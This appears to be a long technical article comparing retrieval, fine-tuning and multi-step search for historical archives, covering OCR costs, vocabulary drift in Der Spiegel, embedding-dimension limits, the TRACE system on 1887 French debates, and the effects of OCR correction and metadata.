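The office first has to turn paper into text. Suppose staff time costs $30 an hour and someone can scan a page a minute. Scanning 150,000 pages then takes 2,500 hours and costs $75,000. Transcribing the images costs only $300, at 2,000 tokens per image and the half-price batch rate that Google offers for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of that, $112.50 is for reading the images and $187.50 is for writing the text. The total will double in January 2027, when an introductory discount ends. Correcting the text by hand at five minutes a page would cost $375,000, so the office would probably correct very few pages.

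Every approach needs the scans and the text, so their cost doesn't favour one over another. But training requires the office to find errors in the text before it pays for the rewritings, whereas with retrieval it can wait until a reader notices that "Pascoe" has become "Pascoc" and fix it then for a fraction of a cent.

Updates and deletions also cost more with training. A new box of 500 pages contains about 333,000 tokens, which cost less than a cent to embed for retrieval. Rewriting those pages 350 times and training on the result costs about $150, and training on the new material alone may damage what the model learned from the old. Deleting a document costs almost nothing with retrieval, but retraining the model without it costs about $15,400, assuming the office kept the rewritings and recorded which document each one came from.

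The company hosting a trained model can also stop supporting it. In June 2026, Thinking Machines retired Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Lin and colleagues trained with Active Reading, so customers can no longer train or run it there. A LoRA adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so after a retirement the office would have to run the old model elsewhere or pay for training again. Renting an accelerator continuously at, say, $2 an hour would cost about $17,500 a year, however few questions people asked. With retrieval, the office can switch to a new answering model without changing the index. Replacing the encoder costs only another $2.50, plus some staff time for setup.

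Licences may rule out some approaches. A newspaper publisher might let the office index its back issues and show short extracts, but not train a model on them or send whole volumes to an outside company. The office should settle what its licences allow before it compares prices.

### Staff time spent checking answers

The largest running cost will usually be the time people spend checking what the model wrote. The cost formula then becomes

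$$T(q)=F+(c+wh)\,q$$

where $w$ is the hourly cost of staff and $h$ is the number of hours spent checking each answer.

Suppose an answer cites five passages and a member of staff takes two minutes to compare each with the sentence it supports. Checking then takes ten minutes and costs $5, which is 250 times the two cents spent on computing. For 10,000 questions, the office would pay $200 for plain retrieval and $50,000 for checking. Not every casual question needs checking, but even if staff check only one answer in 20, checking costs an average of 25 cents per question, more than ten times the cost of computing.

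The trained model may never break even once checking is included, because staff have to search for the evidence behind its answers themselves. If this takes 30 minutes instead of ten, each checked answer costs $15 instead of $5. The trained model then saves two cents of computing per question but adds $10 of labour. Staff would also want the $2.50 index to search for the evidence.

Checking time also affects how much the office should spend on a better search. Multi-step search costs 41 cents more per question than plain retrieval, which equals 49 seconds of work at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself if it saves the reader a minute. A prompt of 900,000 tokens would have to save about three and a half minutes to break even.

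A more expensive search can also give staff more to read. Bian and colleagues ran their system with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The more expensive model cost about three cents more per question and accepted 91.5% of the relevant documents, compared with 87.9% for the cheaper one. But it accepted 10.4 documents per question rather than 7.0, and on average only 24% of them were relevant, compared with 39% for the cheaper model. At two minutes per document, the extra 3.4 documents cost $3.40 of staff time per question. A historian who must not miss a source might pay that, but the cheaper model is better for routine enquiries.

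## Keyword and embedding search in thirty years of Der Spiegel

Plain retrieval costs about two cents a question, but a cheap answer is no use if the search misses the right passages. The risk is greater in a collection that covers many years, because the words for a thing change. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026), in *HistoRAG*, measured this in 102,189 articles that the West German news magazine *Der Spiegel* published between 1950 and 1979. (Another paper called *HistoRAG* (2026) describes an unrelated teaching assistant for scanned local history archives.)

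Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann wanted to know how West Germans wrote about computers and automation, and what they hoped for and feared from them. Their software cut the articles into about 200,000 passages and encoded each as a vector of 768 numbers. The subject is a good test of keyword and embedding search because its vocabulary changed so much. Early articles called the computer an "Elektronenhirn" (electronic brain). By the late 1960s the usual word was "Computer", and in the 1970s "EDV", the German abbreviation for electronic data processing, became common.

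### Changing words and uneven coverage

The researchers made three lists of search terms, one for each decade, and examined the top 50 embedding search results for each list. With the 1950s terms, 48% of the results came from the 1950s, which make up 24% of the collection. With the 1970s terms, 72% came from the 1970s and none from the 1950s. A random draw of 50 passages would include nothing from the 1950s about once in 700,000 tries.

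Embedding search is supposed to find passages that use different words for the same thing. It evidently only partly succeeds, since a historian who searched for "Computer" and "EDV" would have missed the whole decade in which the public first read about computers.

The obvious fix is to search for the terms of all three decades at once. The next table shows the percentage of results from each decade. The keyword search returned every article with at least one computing term.

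| | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 23.6 | 35.5 | 41.0 |
| Embedding search, 1970s terms | 0 | 28 | 72 |
| Embedding search, all terms | 28.4 | 38.4 | 33.3 |
| Keyword search | 10.7 | about 28 | over 61 |

The combined search does not look well balanced by five-year period, although it does by decade. The years 1950 to 1954 supplied 10.9% of the collection but only 4.2% of the results, while 1965 to 1969 supplied 18.7% of the collection and 29.2% of the results.

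This second finding is much weaker than the first. If the combined search also returned 50 passages, 4.2% is about two of them, compared with five or six for a proportional share. A random draw would contain two or fewer about 8% of the time. The magazine may also have written little about computers in the early 1950s, in which case a good search should return few passages from that period. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann accept this and use the make-up of the collection only as a point of reference.

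Uneven coverage is their second explanation for the skew, besides changing words. Suppose the local historian searches her harbour papers from 1880 to 1911 for "industrial action". The 1911 strike filled the newspapers, and 80 passages about it have similarity scores between 0.76 and 0.80. An 1889 strike left only six passages, which score around 0.74, partly because the reporter called it a "turn-out". The top 50 results are therefore all about 1911. Even if the 1889 reporter had used her words and the six passages had scored 0.77, most of them could still have ranked below fiftieth.

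Bian and colleagues cite earlier work in which embedding search failed on historical vocabulary and keyword search did better. In the *Spiegel* collection, keyword search was more skewed than embedding search, although that depends on the keyword list. To extend such a list, Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann trained separate word vectors on the magazine itself. Given "Computer", the software returned "Elektronenhirne", which occurs only 16 times in the collection. The same method might lead the historian from "strike" to "turn-out". It helps with changes in vocabulary but doesn't correct uneven coverage.

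### Retrieving an equal number from each period

Dividing the years into periods and taking the same number of passages from each solves both problems. With six five-year periods and 20 passages from each, the historian of computing gets 120 passages, and those from 1950 to 1954 are ranked only against one another. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann compare this to the stratified samples that historians already draw when they study change over time.

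The articles that this method added had a lower average similarity (0.703) than those they displaced (0.753). That is a sizeable difference in this system, where the scores of 120 reader letters in a later test all lay between 0.733 and 0.808. But similarity alone doesn't show how many useful articles the historian gained or lost.

A quota also makes the search return passages from periods that have no relevant ones, and the number of results no longer shows how much people wrote on a subject. If the historian gets 20 passages from 1885 to 1889 and 20 from 1910 to 1914, she can't conclude that strikes were equally prominent in both periods. For a question about a single event, she should switch the quotas off, as the *Spiegel* system allows. For a question about change over decades, they seem worth the extra reading, because she can discard a marginal passage in seconds but has no way to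 notice that a relevant one is missing.

### Similarity is a poor guide to relevance

After the search, a language model in the *Spiegel* system reads each passage and scores its relevance from 1 to 10, using criteria written by the historian. In this case, the top scores were for passages that openly discussed hopes or fears, or in which the people affected spoke for themselves. The model has to give reasons, with evidence from the text, before each score.

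Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann compared these scores with embedding similarity for 120 passages from readers' letters, using Spearman's rank correlation. If no two passages tie, this is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of passages and $d_i$ is the difference between passage $i$'s rank by similarity and its rank by relevance. It is 1 when the two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For four letters ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 by similarity and 3, 1, 2, 4 by relevance, the squared differences add up to 6, and $\rho$ is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

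For the 120 passages, $\rho$ was 0.275, so the similarity ranking accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the relevance ranking ($\rho^2 = 0.076$).

One of the least similar passages, from a 1956 item called "Rationalisierer raus" (Rationalisers out), scored 9 out of 10 for relevance. It is about older workers who feared that automatic machinery would replace them, but it uses few computing terms. A 1953 item with more of the expected words had a higher similarity but scored only 6 for relevance, because it discussed technical progress in general terms.

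The true correlation is probably stronger than 0.275. The search had already selected all 120 passages for their similarity to the question, and the model gave 87.5% of them a score of 8 or more, so both measures covered a narrow range. The relevance score is also another model's judgement under one set of criteria rather than ground truth, so a low correlation can't show which measure a historian would agree with.

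Four models then scored the same 30 letters to test how much the scores depend on the model. They ranked the letters in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models, but they used the scale very differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek Reasoner averaged about 4.3 to 4.4 and were within a point of each other on every letter. Mistral Large never scored a letter below 5, even one about Japanese economic competition that it described as having no connection with technology. Its scores were within a point of Claude's on only 27% of the letters.

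A rule such as "keep everything that scores 7 or more" would therefore produce very different collections with different models. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann recommend keeping a fixed percentage instead. This makes models comparable, but it keeps the top tenth of the results even when none of them are useful. The 30 letters included many clear-cut cases, so the models would probably agree less on harder ones. Models that agree can also be making the same mistake.

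### What each search found

Readers' letters are hard to find by keyword because their writers use everyday language. Letters make up 11% of the collection but only 3.9% (163) of the articles that contain a computing term. An embedding search that drew equally from each decade returned passages from 134 letters. Only 21 of the 276 letters found were in both sets.

The small overlap is a good reason to run both searches, but it is partly a result of the design. If the 163 letters are spread over time like the other keyword results, about 100 date from the 1970s, and the embedding search could return only 50 passages from that decade.

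Of the 21 letters that both searches found, 16 scored 7 or more for relevance, compared with 26 of the 113 that only the embedding search found. The embedding search therefore added 26 relevant letters that the keyword list could not have found, because they used words such as "Rationalisierung" (rationalisation) or "Arbeitslosigkeit" (unemployment). Adding "Arbeitslosigkeit" to the list would have brought in thousands of articles unrelated to computers. But the other 87 letters were mostly irrelevant, and a person or program has to filter them out.

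In a preliminary check, Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann had a model score the 142 letters that only the keyword search found, and most of those seemed highly relevant too. The results therefore do not show that embedding search found more of the relevant letters, and they make no claim about which method has the better recall. They also point out that computing has unusually distinctive vocabulary, which favours keywords.

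These results all come from one magazine in one language on one subject, and several come only from readers' letters. No historians outside the project have tried the system in a formal study, so it is unclear whether the extra steps help them or just slow them down. The vocabulary result is the most likely to hold elsewhere, because it is large and has an obvious cause.

### From the summaries back to the letters

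The researchers next chose 65 letters, keeping those with high relevance scores, dropping those with the lowest and reading the ones in between. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 then wrote long summaries of readers' hopes, fears and changes of mood.

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann traced some of the claims back to their sources. Several summaries opened with a 1955 quotation from the British politician Peter Thorneycroft about factories without people, and mentioned a raised glass. The source contained this detail, which is vivid enough that a model might have invented it. A reader's complaint that the magazine's coverage "practically creates a mood of panic" was also in the source. These examples are encouraging, but they don't establish an error rate.

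The mistake they did find was that the summaries took "Rationalisierung" to mean only automation or the loss of jobs to machines. For readers in the 1950s, the word also recalled the Weimar Republic's rationalisation movement, a campaign for industrial efficiency in the 1920s. The retrieved letters didn't explain this, presumably because their writers had no need to. Checking quotations can't reveal such an error, since every quoted word is correct. To catch it, a historian has to know the period or retrieve older texts in which people argue about the word.

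Telling the model to avoid anachronism may not be enough. In *Évaluation des architectures RAG pour la synthèse orientée requête de corpus d’articles*, Gautheron built a retrieval system over 733 articles published between 1979 and 2003 in a French journal on computing and medieval history. The prompt forbade modern terms such as "Big Data" unless they were in the source, and told the model to report an author's hopes as hopes. Gautheron still found concepts used in something other than their original sense, confused chronology, and individual positions presented as general truths. But Gautheron examined only one summary in detail, and the model was small, so newer ones may follow the instructions better.

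Several summaries also put a change of mood in 1964, when anxious readers responded to a cover story on automation. This would be new to historians, because an established account places the turn from enthusiasm to anxiety about computers in the late 1970s, with a 1978 *Spiegel* cover as its symbol.

This remains a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. The relevance criteria favoured letters that expressed hopes or fears, so the 65 letters can't show how common fear was. The letter about a mood of panic is also ambiguous. Its writer accused the magazine of contradicting itself by spreading panic in an editorial and playing down the danger in an interview, which is evidence about the magazine's tone at least as much as about the public's mood. To test the claim, a historian would need to read all the letters about automation from before and after 1964, including the indifferent ones,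 and preferably those in other newspapers too.

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann call such texts *Zwischentexte*, or intermediate texts, and treat everything in them as a proposal for the historian to test. The texts are labelled as machine-written and include references to the letters. This seems right for claims like the one about 1964, because a model can usefully suggest where to look even when it turns out to be wrong.

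They reject autonomous multi-step search for the same reason. In their system, the historian describes the material to gather, reviews the results, and only then asks a question about the sources she has approved. An autonomous system makes many small choices about what to search for and what to discard, and the historian can't dispute them because she never sees them. They would allow automation for tasks with clear right answers, such as formatting references.

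This is a good argument against hidden choices, but a weaker one against autonomous search itself. Software can record every query a model issues and its reason for rejecting each document, and a historian can inspect that record. Their own procedure also dropped the lowest-scoring letters automatically. It matters more whether anyone has time to read the record.

### A limit on what vectors can represent

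Embedding search may also have a mathematical limit that no encoder can overcome. Suppose four passages have vectors of two numbers each, all of length 1, and lie on a circle in the order A, B, C, D. The two best results for any question are the two passages nearest to its vector around the circle, so they are always neighbours. They can't be A and C, because any arc that contains both also contains B or D. If A reports the wage cut and C the pickets, no wording of the question will return exactly those two.

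Longer vectors allow more combinations, but Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, show that the number is always limited. Suppose that for every possible set of $k$ documents out of $n$ there has to be a question that returns exactly that set, and that each relevant document has to score at least $g$ higher than each irrelevant one. If all the vectors have length 1, the number of values $d$ in each vector must satisfy

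$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{2}{g}\right)^d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\ge\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+2/g)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of possible sets.

The proof takes two different sets, $S$ and $T$, with question vectors $u_S$ and $u_T$. Some document $i$ is in $S$ but not $T$, and some document $j$ is in $T$ but not $S$. The first question scores $i$ at least $g$ above $j$, and the second scores $j$ at least $g$ above $i$. Adding the two conditions gives

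$$(u_S-u_T)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 2g$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the document vectors. Two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so $u_S$ and $u_T$ must be at least $g$ apart. Every set therefore needs a question vector of its own, at a distance of at least $g$ from all the others. Balls of radius $g/2$ around these vectors don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+g/2$. Volume in $d$ dimensions grows with the $d$th power of the radius, so at most $((1+g/2)/(g/2))^d$ small balls fit, which is the bound above.

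The ten best results from the 200,000 *Spiegel* passages can form about 3 × 10<sup>46</sup> different sets. With a gap of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, the formula gives a minimum of 45 numbers per vector, but far more may be needed in practice. The *Spiegel* vectors have 768. In a separate test, they ignored language and let a program adjust the vectors directly until every pair of documents had a question that returned it. With 45 numbers per vector, the program first failed at 626 documents. Their fitted curve puts the failure point for 768 numbers at about 1.7 million documents, but that is a very long extrapolation.

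### The LIMIT test and the replies to it

To see whether real encoders run into trouble, Weller and colleagues created LIMIT, a set of 50,000 invented profiles of people and the things they like. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two profiles contain the answer. The answers come from only 46 of the profiles, paired in nearly every possible way. A smaller version contains just those 46. These are the results for some of the methods, as recall in per cent:

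| Method | 50,000 profiles, recall at 100 | 46 profiles, recall at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| Promptriever | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| Gemini Embeddings | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 Embeddings | 4.8 | 19.0 |

The last three are ordinary encoders with one vector per text, and they did very badly on questions that are easy to answer with the profiles in hand. GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model, which stores a vector for every token. It scores a document by finding the best match for each token of the question and adding up the similarity scores.

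BM25 did well because the questions and profiles used the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small set of profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and most of the ordinary encoders then beat it. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given all 46 original profiles in one prompt.

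Several later papers accept these scores but deny that vector length explains them. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, show that without a required gap, the necessary length depends on the number of results, $k$, not the size of the collection. Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, also show this, with a length of $2k+1$. LIMIT has two correct profiles per question, so five numbers per vector would be enough, but the tested encoders had over a thousand.

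That is correct, but five numbers would not work on a real computer. According to Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, the construction behind this formula guarantees only a tiny gap, around 10<sup>−20</sup> for 50,000 documents, which any rounding would erase. Weller and colleagues had published a version of their limit without a gap, and now present it as the weaker result.

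Bangachev and colleagues prove that vectors can come close to the best possible gap when their length is some constant times $k\ln(n/k)$. For 50 results ($k$) from 200,000 passages ($n$), $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 415. The required length also depends on the constant, but it grows very slowly with the size of the collection, which helps explain why embedding search can work on billions of documents.

The best possible gap shrinks as the list of results gets longer. Wang and colleagues estimate it at about $1/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ results from a large collection, whatever the length of the vectors, which gives 0.1 for 100 results. Weller and colleagues calculated minimum vector lengths for 100 and 1,000 results with a gap of 0.2, but by Wang's estimate no length would be enough in either case. This matters less in practice because nobody needs every possible set of results, and most sets of 100 *Spiegel*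 passages have nothing in common that anyone would ask about.

If length isn't the problem, the encoders must be placing texts badly. Archish S and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar material, since few real documents are long lists of unrelated likes. When they trained an ordinary encoder on part of LIMIT, its recall at 10 rose from about 1% to 40%, while a multi-vector model's rose from 40% to 98%. Weller and colleagues had reached only 2.8% by training on similar questions about other items, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the training data. The training also reduced recall on a standard web search test, by more than 40% for the ordinary encoder and about 1% for the multi-vector model.

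The most direct evidence comes from Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*. They kept the document vectors of 20 datasets fixed and, for each question, calculated a question vector that ranked the correct documents as high as possible. These vectors reached a recall of at least 95% on nearly all the datasets. Real encoders, which produce the vector from the question alone, rarely exceeded 50%. So good question vectors usually exist, but the encoders don't produce them.

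With only one correct document, the ideal question vector is that document's own vector, so the 95% is less impressive than it sounds. But it does show that vector length wasn't what limited the encoders. Training them further on each dataset didn't solve the problem. On BRIGHT, a set of difficult questions, one encoder reached 98.2% on the questions it had trained on and 24.5% on new ones. Wikum and colleagues also construct an artificial task in which a small network could find every correct document, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than guessing. It is unclear how many real searches resemble that task.

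The missing 1950s passages in the *Spiegel* test are probably a failure of the same kind. Searches with the 1950s terms did retrieve passages from that decade, so the right vectors were in the index, but the encoder placed the 1970s terms too far from them. Longer vectors probably wouldn't help. A multi-vector model might, but it makes the index larger and searches slower, and its advantage on LIMIT came from questions that shared words with the profiles.

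Archish S and colleagues also found that irrelevant documents can push relevant ones out of the search results. When they added a million web passages to a small scientific collection, recall at 10 fell by roughly 20% for ordinary encoders. The record office might see the same effect when it adds the papers of neighbouring ports, because documents about strikes there could displace those about the strike the historian is studying. Searching each port separately would avoid this, much as searching each period separately kept the 1950s in the *Spiegel* results.

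## Multi-step search in badly scanned French newspapers and debates

For each question, a model can choose which part of a collection to search, so the historian does not have to. TRACE, which Bian and colleagues tested on a French archive, splits a question into parts, searches one source at a time and assesses the results before searching again.

The archive described in *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* (Pellet, Perez and Puren, 2026) contains 3,386 documents from 1887, with many OCR errors. Of these, 3,229 come from the debates of the Chamber of Deputies and only 157 are newspaper reports on those debates, 78 from the monarchist *Le Gaulois* and 79 from *L'Intransigeant*, a socialist paper that was drifting towards populism. Of the 1,752 test questions, 889 need one document and the rest combine sources, for example by asking how the press described a deputy's speech. A language model wrote the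 questions from selected documents, and a historian checked the questions. A search gets credit only for finding those selected documents.

### One question, step by step

An invented question of the same kind is "In 1887, how did the minister of agriculture defend a higher duty on foreign wheat, and how did *L'Intransigeant* describe his speech?"

A model first splits the question into sub-questions, each aimed at one source. The first is what the minister argued, which the software will look for in the debates. The second is how the newspaper described the speech.

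For each sub-question, the software runs a keyword search and an embedding search within the chosen source. If the sub-question contains a definite date, it also runs a date search, which scores documents higher the closer they are to that date. A document's place in the keyword and embedding lists depends only on its best passage, so a very long debate can't fill a list by itself. The software then merges the lists by reciprocal-rank fusion:

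$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_i\frac{1}{k+r_i(d)},\qquad k=60$$

Here $r_i(d)$ is the rank of document $d$ in list $i$, and a list that lacks the document adds nothing. (This $k$ is a setting, unrelated to the $k$ in recall at $k$.) If a customs table comes first in the keyword list but is missing from the embedding list, it scores 1/61, or 0.016. The minister's speech comes fifth in one list and eighth in the other, so it scores 1/65 + 1/68 = 0.030 and ranks higher. With $k=0$ the table would score 1 and the speech 0.325, so the large $k$ favours documents that appear in several lists. The method uses only ranks, so BM25 scores and cosine similarities don't have to be put on a common scale.

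Next, the model reviews the passages and accepts, rejects or holds each one. It accepts the speech and records a reason of at most 120 characters, such as "Minister says the duty protects small farmers from American wheat". It rejects a passage about leave of absence, but the software excludes only that passage, so other parts of the same debate can still appear in results. The model can then search again by keyword, meaning, date or exact string. When it finishes, it writes a briefing for the next sub-question, noting that the minister spoke on 15 February.

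The second sub-question can now include that date. The model finds a report that mocks "the bakers' enemy" without naming anyone, and holds it. It then accepts a report from 16 February that gives the minister this nickname. Before moving on, it rechecks the held passages against those it has accepted, and accepts the first report too.

Finally, the software merges the accepted documents and puts those accepted under the most sub-questions first. A model breaks ties using the recorded reasons, without rereading the documents. TRACE gives the historian this ranked list instead of a written answer. Each document comes with the sub-question, the search that found it and the reason for accepting it.

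### Where the extra steps helped

The table gives recall at 10 as a percentage. "Shared name" questions connect a debate and a newspaper report through a person or event, and comparative questions contrast the views of different sources.

| System | One document | General, several sources | Shared name | Comparative | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 77.4 | 59.6 | 62.3 | 18.0 | 64.3 |
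| Embedding search | 87.9 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 30.2 | 73.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 (graph) | 87.9 | 66.9 | 66.5 | 32.3 | 73.7 |
| LinearRAG (graph) | 87.5 | 65.6 | 67.3 | 28.1 | 72.7 |
| A-RAG (multi-step) | 43.9 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 10.7 | 38.5 |
| MA-RAG (multi-step) | 63.6 | 60.3 | 63.0 | 27.3 | 58.6 |
| TRACE (multi-step) | 89.3 | 88.9 | 75.0 | 67.4 | 85.6 |

On questions that need one document, TRACE beat embedding search by only 1.4 points, or about 12 questions. Nearly all of its advantage came from questions that combine sources. Among these, the margin was widest on the 192 comparative questions, but the 529 general questions contributed more to the total because there were more of them.

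Part of the reason is that newspapers make up less than 5% of the collection. In an earlier test by Pellet and colleagues, debates made up 80.6% of the top three results, and the search often returned them even when answering a question required two newspaper reports. TRACE avoids this by searching each source separately. Finding the right report among the 78 from *Le Gaulois* is not very hard, since ten drawn at random would include it 13% of the time. A historian could restrict the search the same way by choosing a source from a menu. Bian and colleagues did not test a plain search run once per source, so it is unclear how much of the gain on comparative questions depends on having a model plan the search.

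Repeated searching did not help in itself. The other two multi-step systems, A-RAG and MA-RAG, both did worse than a single embedding search. Neither ranks its results, so Bian and colleagues ranked the documents in the order each system found them, which may have lowered their scores. But even counting every document they found, A-RAG found 51.7% of the reference documents and MA-RAG 69.7%.

TRACE's search loop alone reached 68.8%, which is also below embedding search. Splitting the question into sub-questions raised this to 77.7%, and passing on briefings and revising the plan raised it to 80.1%. Starting each sub-question from the merged lists brought it to 85.1%. The option to hold a passage added only half a point. The model did not split 18 of the multi-source questions, and TRACE failed on 13 of those.

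The two graph-based systems extract names from the text, link them in a network and use the links to find related documents. They added almost nothing, because embedding search had already returned about seven of their top ten documents. HippoRAG 2 gained 98 reference documents over embedding search and lost 86, while LinearRAG gained 113 and lost 132. OCR errors are one likely cause, since a misspelt surname becomes a separate person in the network. The type of question may be another, since a question that compares two newspapers needs one report from each, but a link through a minister's name leads to every debate in which he spoke. Bian and colleagues did not repeat the test on clean text, which would have separated these explanations.

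### What TRACE missed

Bian and colleagues traced each missed reference document to a cause. No search found 36.5% of them. Searches returned another 36.8%, but the model wrongly rejected them as irrelevant. It kept 9.3% on hold and never accepted them. The remaining 17.4% were accepted but ranked below tenth place. A better index would not have helped with the nearly half that reached the model but were not accepted.

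The system is meant to provide a visible trail, but the trail covers only the documents on the list, so it leaves out those wrongly rejected. Bian and colleagues plan to let users inspect held documents before the system discards them. That seems worthwhile, but it would cover only the held 9.3%, and four times as many documents are wrongly rejected.

On average, only 39.3% of the documents that TRACE accepted for a question were in the reference set. This figure probably understates TRACE's precision, because a second report of the same speech counts as an error if the question's author didn't use it. Pellet and colleagues call their recall figures a conservative lower bound for the same reason. But nobody has checked how many of the other 60.7% a historian would want to read.

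The test cost about $36, or two cents a question. Each question took an average of 33.8 model calls and, when run alone, nearly three minutes of model time. Running eight questions at once reduced the time to 22 seconds per question.

The sources cover a single year, and Bian and colleagues chose settings such as the number of search steps while developing TRACE on the same collection, so results on another archive could well be worse. Since March 2026, 24 researchers at six institutions have had access to a prototype, but no one has systematically tested whether the recorded reasons save them time or help them spot mistakes.

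### What OCR errors do to each kind of search

Keyword search finds only exact matches. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues, 2026) shows a Swiss notice in which the OCR program Tesseract turned "l'impôt foncier" (the land tax) into "Vimpét foneier". A search for either word would miss that line. Tesseract's word error rate on their sample was 25.9%. If errors were independent, a search would fail about 26% of the time for a word that occurs once in a document, but only 1.7% of the time (0.259³) for a word that occurs three times. Real errors cluster on damaged pages, so the failure rate for repeated words is higher than this, but a surname mentioned once is still much more likely to be missed than the main subject of a long article. *How to do lexical quality estimation* (2016) cites a study in which a 20% error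 rate reduced retrieval performance by about 46% on average, and notes that errors harm search least when documents and queries are long.

Embedding search doesn't need an exact match, but misread characters can still distort its vectors. The encoder breaks an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces, and wrong characters change those pieces, as Mudet and Bakkali (2025) point out in *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Robust Multilingual Document Question Answering*. Misreading "viande" (meat) as "viamde" may therefore shift the vector in an unpredictable direction. The correct words around it still contribute to the vector, so a few errors may do little harm in a long passage, while a misread name in a short notice can do much more.

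Scanning errors don't affect date search if the dates come from the library's catalogue. Exact-string search is the most fragile method when the query is a whole phrase, although a short string such as "imp" would still match "Vimpét".

These differences are a good reason to merge searches. In TRACE, the top-20 lists from keyword and embedding search shared only about six documents on average. Merging the two lists found 78.9% of the reference documents, compared with 70.1% for the better search alone.

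In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) tested recent OCR models on 11 difficult types of document, including historical ones with unusual reading orders. They found that errors of structure and meaning could cause substantial retrieval failures even when few characters were wrong. For example, if the software reads straight across two newspaper columns, it may get every word right but mix a strike report with an advertisement.

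### Correcting the text before indexing it

Konstantinidis and colleagues tested whether correcting the text with a language model first helps. On 94 hand-transcribed snippets, Gemini 3 Flash reduced the word error rate of Apple's OCR software from 12.3% to 7.0%. A weaker model, Qwen3 32B, raised the share of wrong characters from 3.7% to 4.8%, because small models tended to add text of their own.

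They then used 384 questions to search 500,000 passages from Swiss periodicals published from 1762 to 2001. The scores below are for the top ten results, out of 100, and are higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top.

| Search | Original OCR | Corrected text |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| Embedding | 63.7 | 62.9 |
| Both, merged | 74.4 | 69.7 |
| Both, merged and re-sorted | 84.9 | 87.1 |

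Correction made the first three searches slightly or clearly worse and improved the last by about two points. Merging and re-sorting had a much larger effect. In *Conversing with the Past*, Vlachos, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2026) had found similarly small effects from correction in an earlier version with 145,000 articles, where it raised the correctness of answers based on ten results from 48.8% to 48.9%.

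Correcting a whole archive just for search therefore seems a poor use of money if its OCR is already this good. Corrected text is easier to read, but a historian should still quote from the scan because a correction may be a guess.

### Why keyword search did better on weather reports

Bian and colleagues cite *WeatherArchive* (Yu, Du and colleagues, 2025), a study of Canadian newspapers, as their evidence against embedding search on historical texts. The study searched about a million passages from 1880–1899 and 1995–2014 for answers to 335 questions about extreme weather. Keyword search put the right passage in the top three 58.5% of the time, and the best embedding model 57.3%. For the top ten, the figures were 67.8% for keyword search and 74.9% for embeddings. Keyword search did better than embeddings on both measures only when a second model re-sorted its results, which raised its figures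 to 63.9% and 76.1%.

The lead in the top ten is about four questions, and Yu and colleagues did not re-sort the embedding results. The study therefore shows that keyword search with re-sorting works well, but it is weak evidence that embeddings fail on old newspapers.

Even so, keyword search did better there than on the French documents, where it trailed embedding search by nine points overall. The most likely reason is how the researchers made the questions. Yu and colleagues picked passages full of weather keywords, which a question about a flood or a crop failure will usually repeat. The prompt for the French questions favoured paraphrase over the wording of the source, which puts keyword search at a disadvantage. Pellet and colleagues also chose pairs of documents for the multi-source questions by their embedding similarity, which may have helped embedding search.

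The condition of the text probably mattered too. GPT-4o had corrected the Canadian newspapers before the test, so keyword search didn't have to match scanning errors like "foneier". The encoders, languages and passage lengths also differed, and no experiment has separated these causes. An archive choosing between the two methods would learn more from testing both on 50 questions its own readers have asked than from these results.

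### Dates and other metadata

Archives often have catalogue information (metadata) that the text of a page lacks. In *A Preliminary Study of RAG for Taiwanese Historical Archives*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of using this metadata to search 228,135 documents from the Taiwan Provincial Council, with 56 questions written by history students. Adding metadata to each passage before indexing raised the recall of keyword search from 21% to 48%. Re-sorting the top 100 results by metadata alone could lower recall to 8%, because the software then ignored the text of the passages.

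Titles, abstracts and keywords helped much more than dates or names of officials, which is unsurprising because an abstract summarises the document in plain words, whereas thousands of documents may share the date "1990". A date is more useful as a filter. For example, Vlachos and colleagues' Swiss system can limit a question about Garibaldi to newspapers from before 1880. Its successor also gives dates, places and names to the model that re-sorts the results, but Konstantinidis and colleagues don't report how much this helps.

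A model can still answer badly when the search finds the right date. In a second Taiwanese collection, the diaries of a seventeenth-century Dutch fort, questions about time produced the worst answers, even though the search found more of the relevant passages for them than for questions about several people or things. Metadata can also cause errors. In one answer about the council, GPT-4o took a session name from one document's title and attached it to a passage from another document.

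### Multi-step search against a good fixed search

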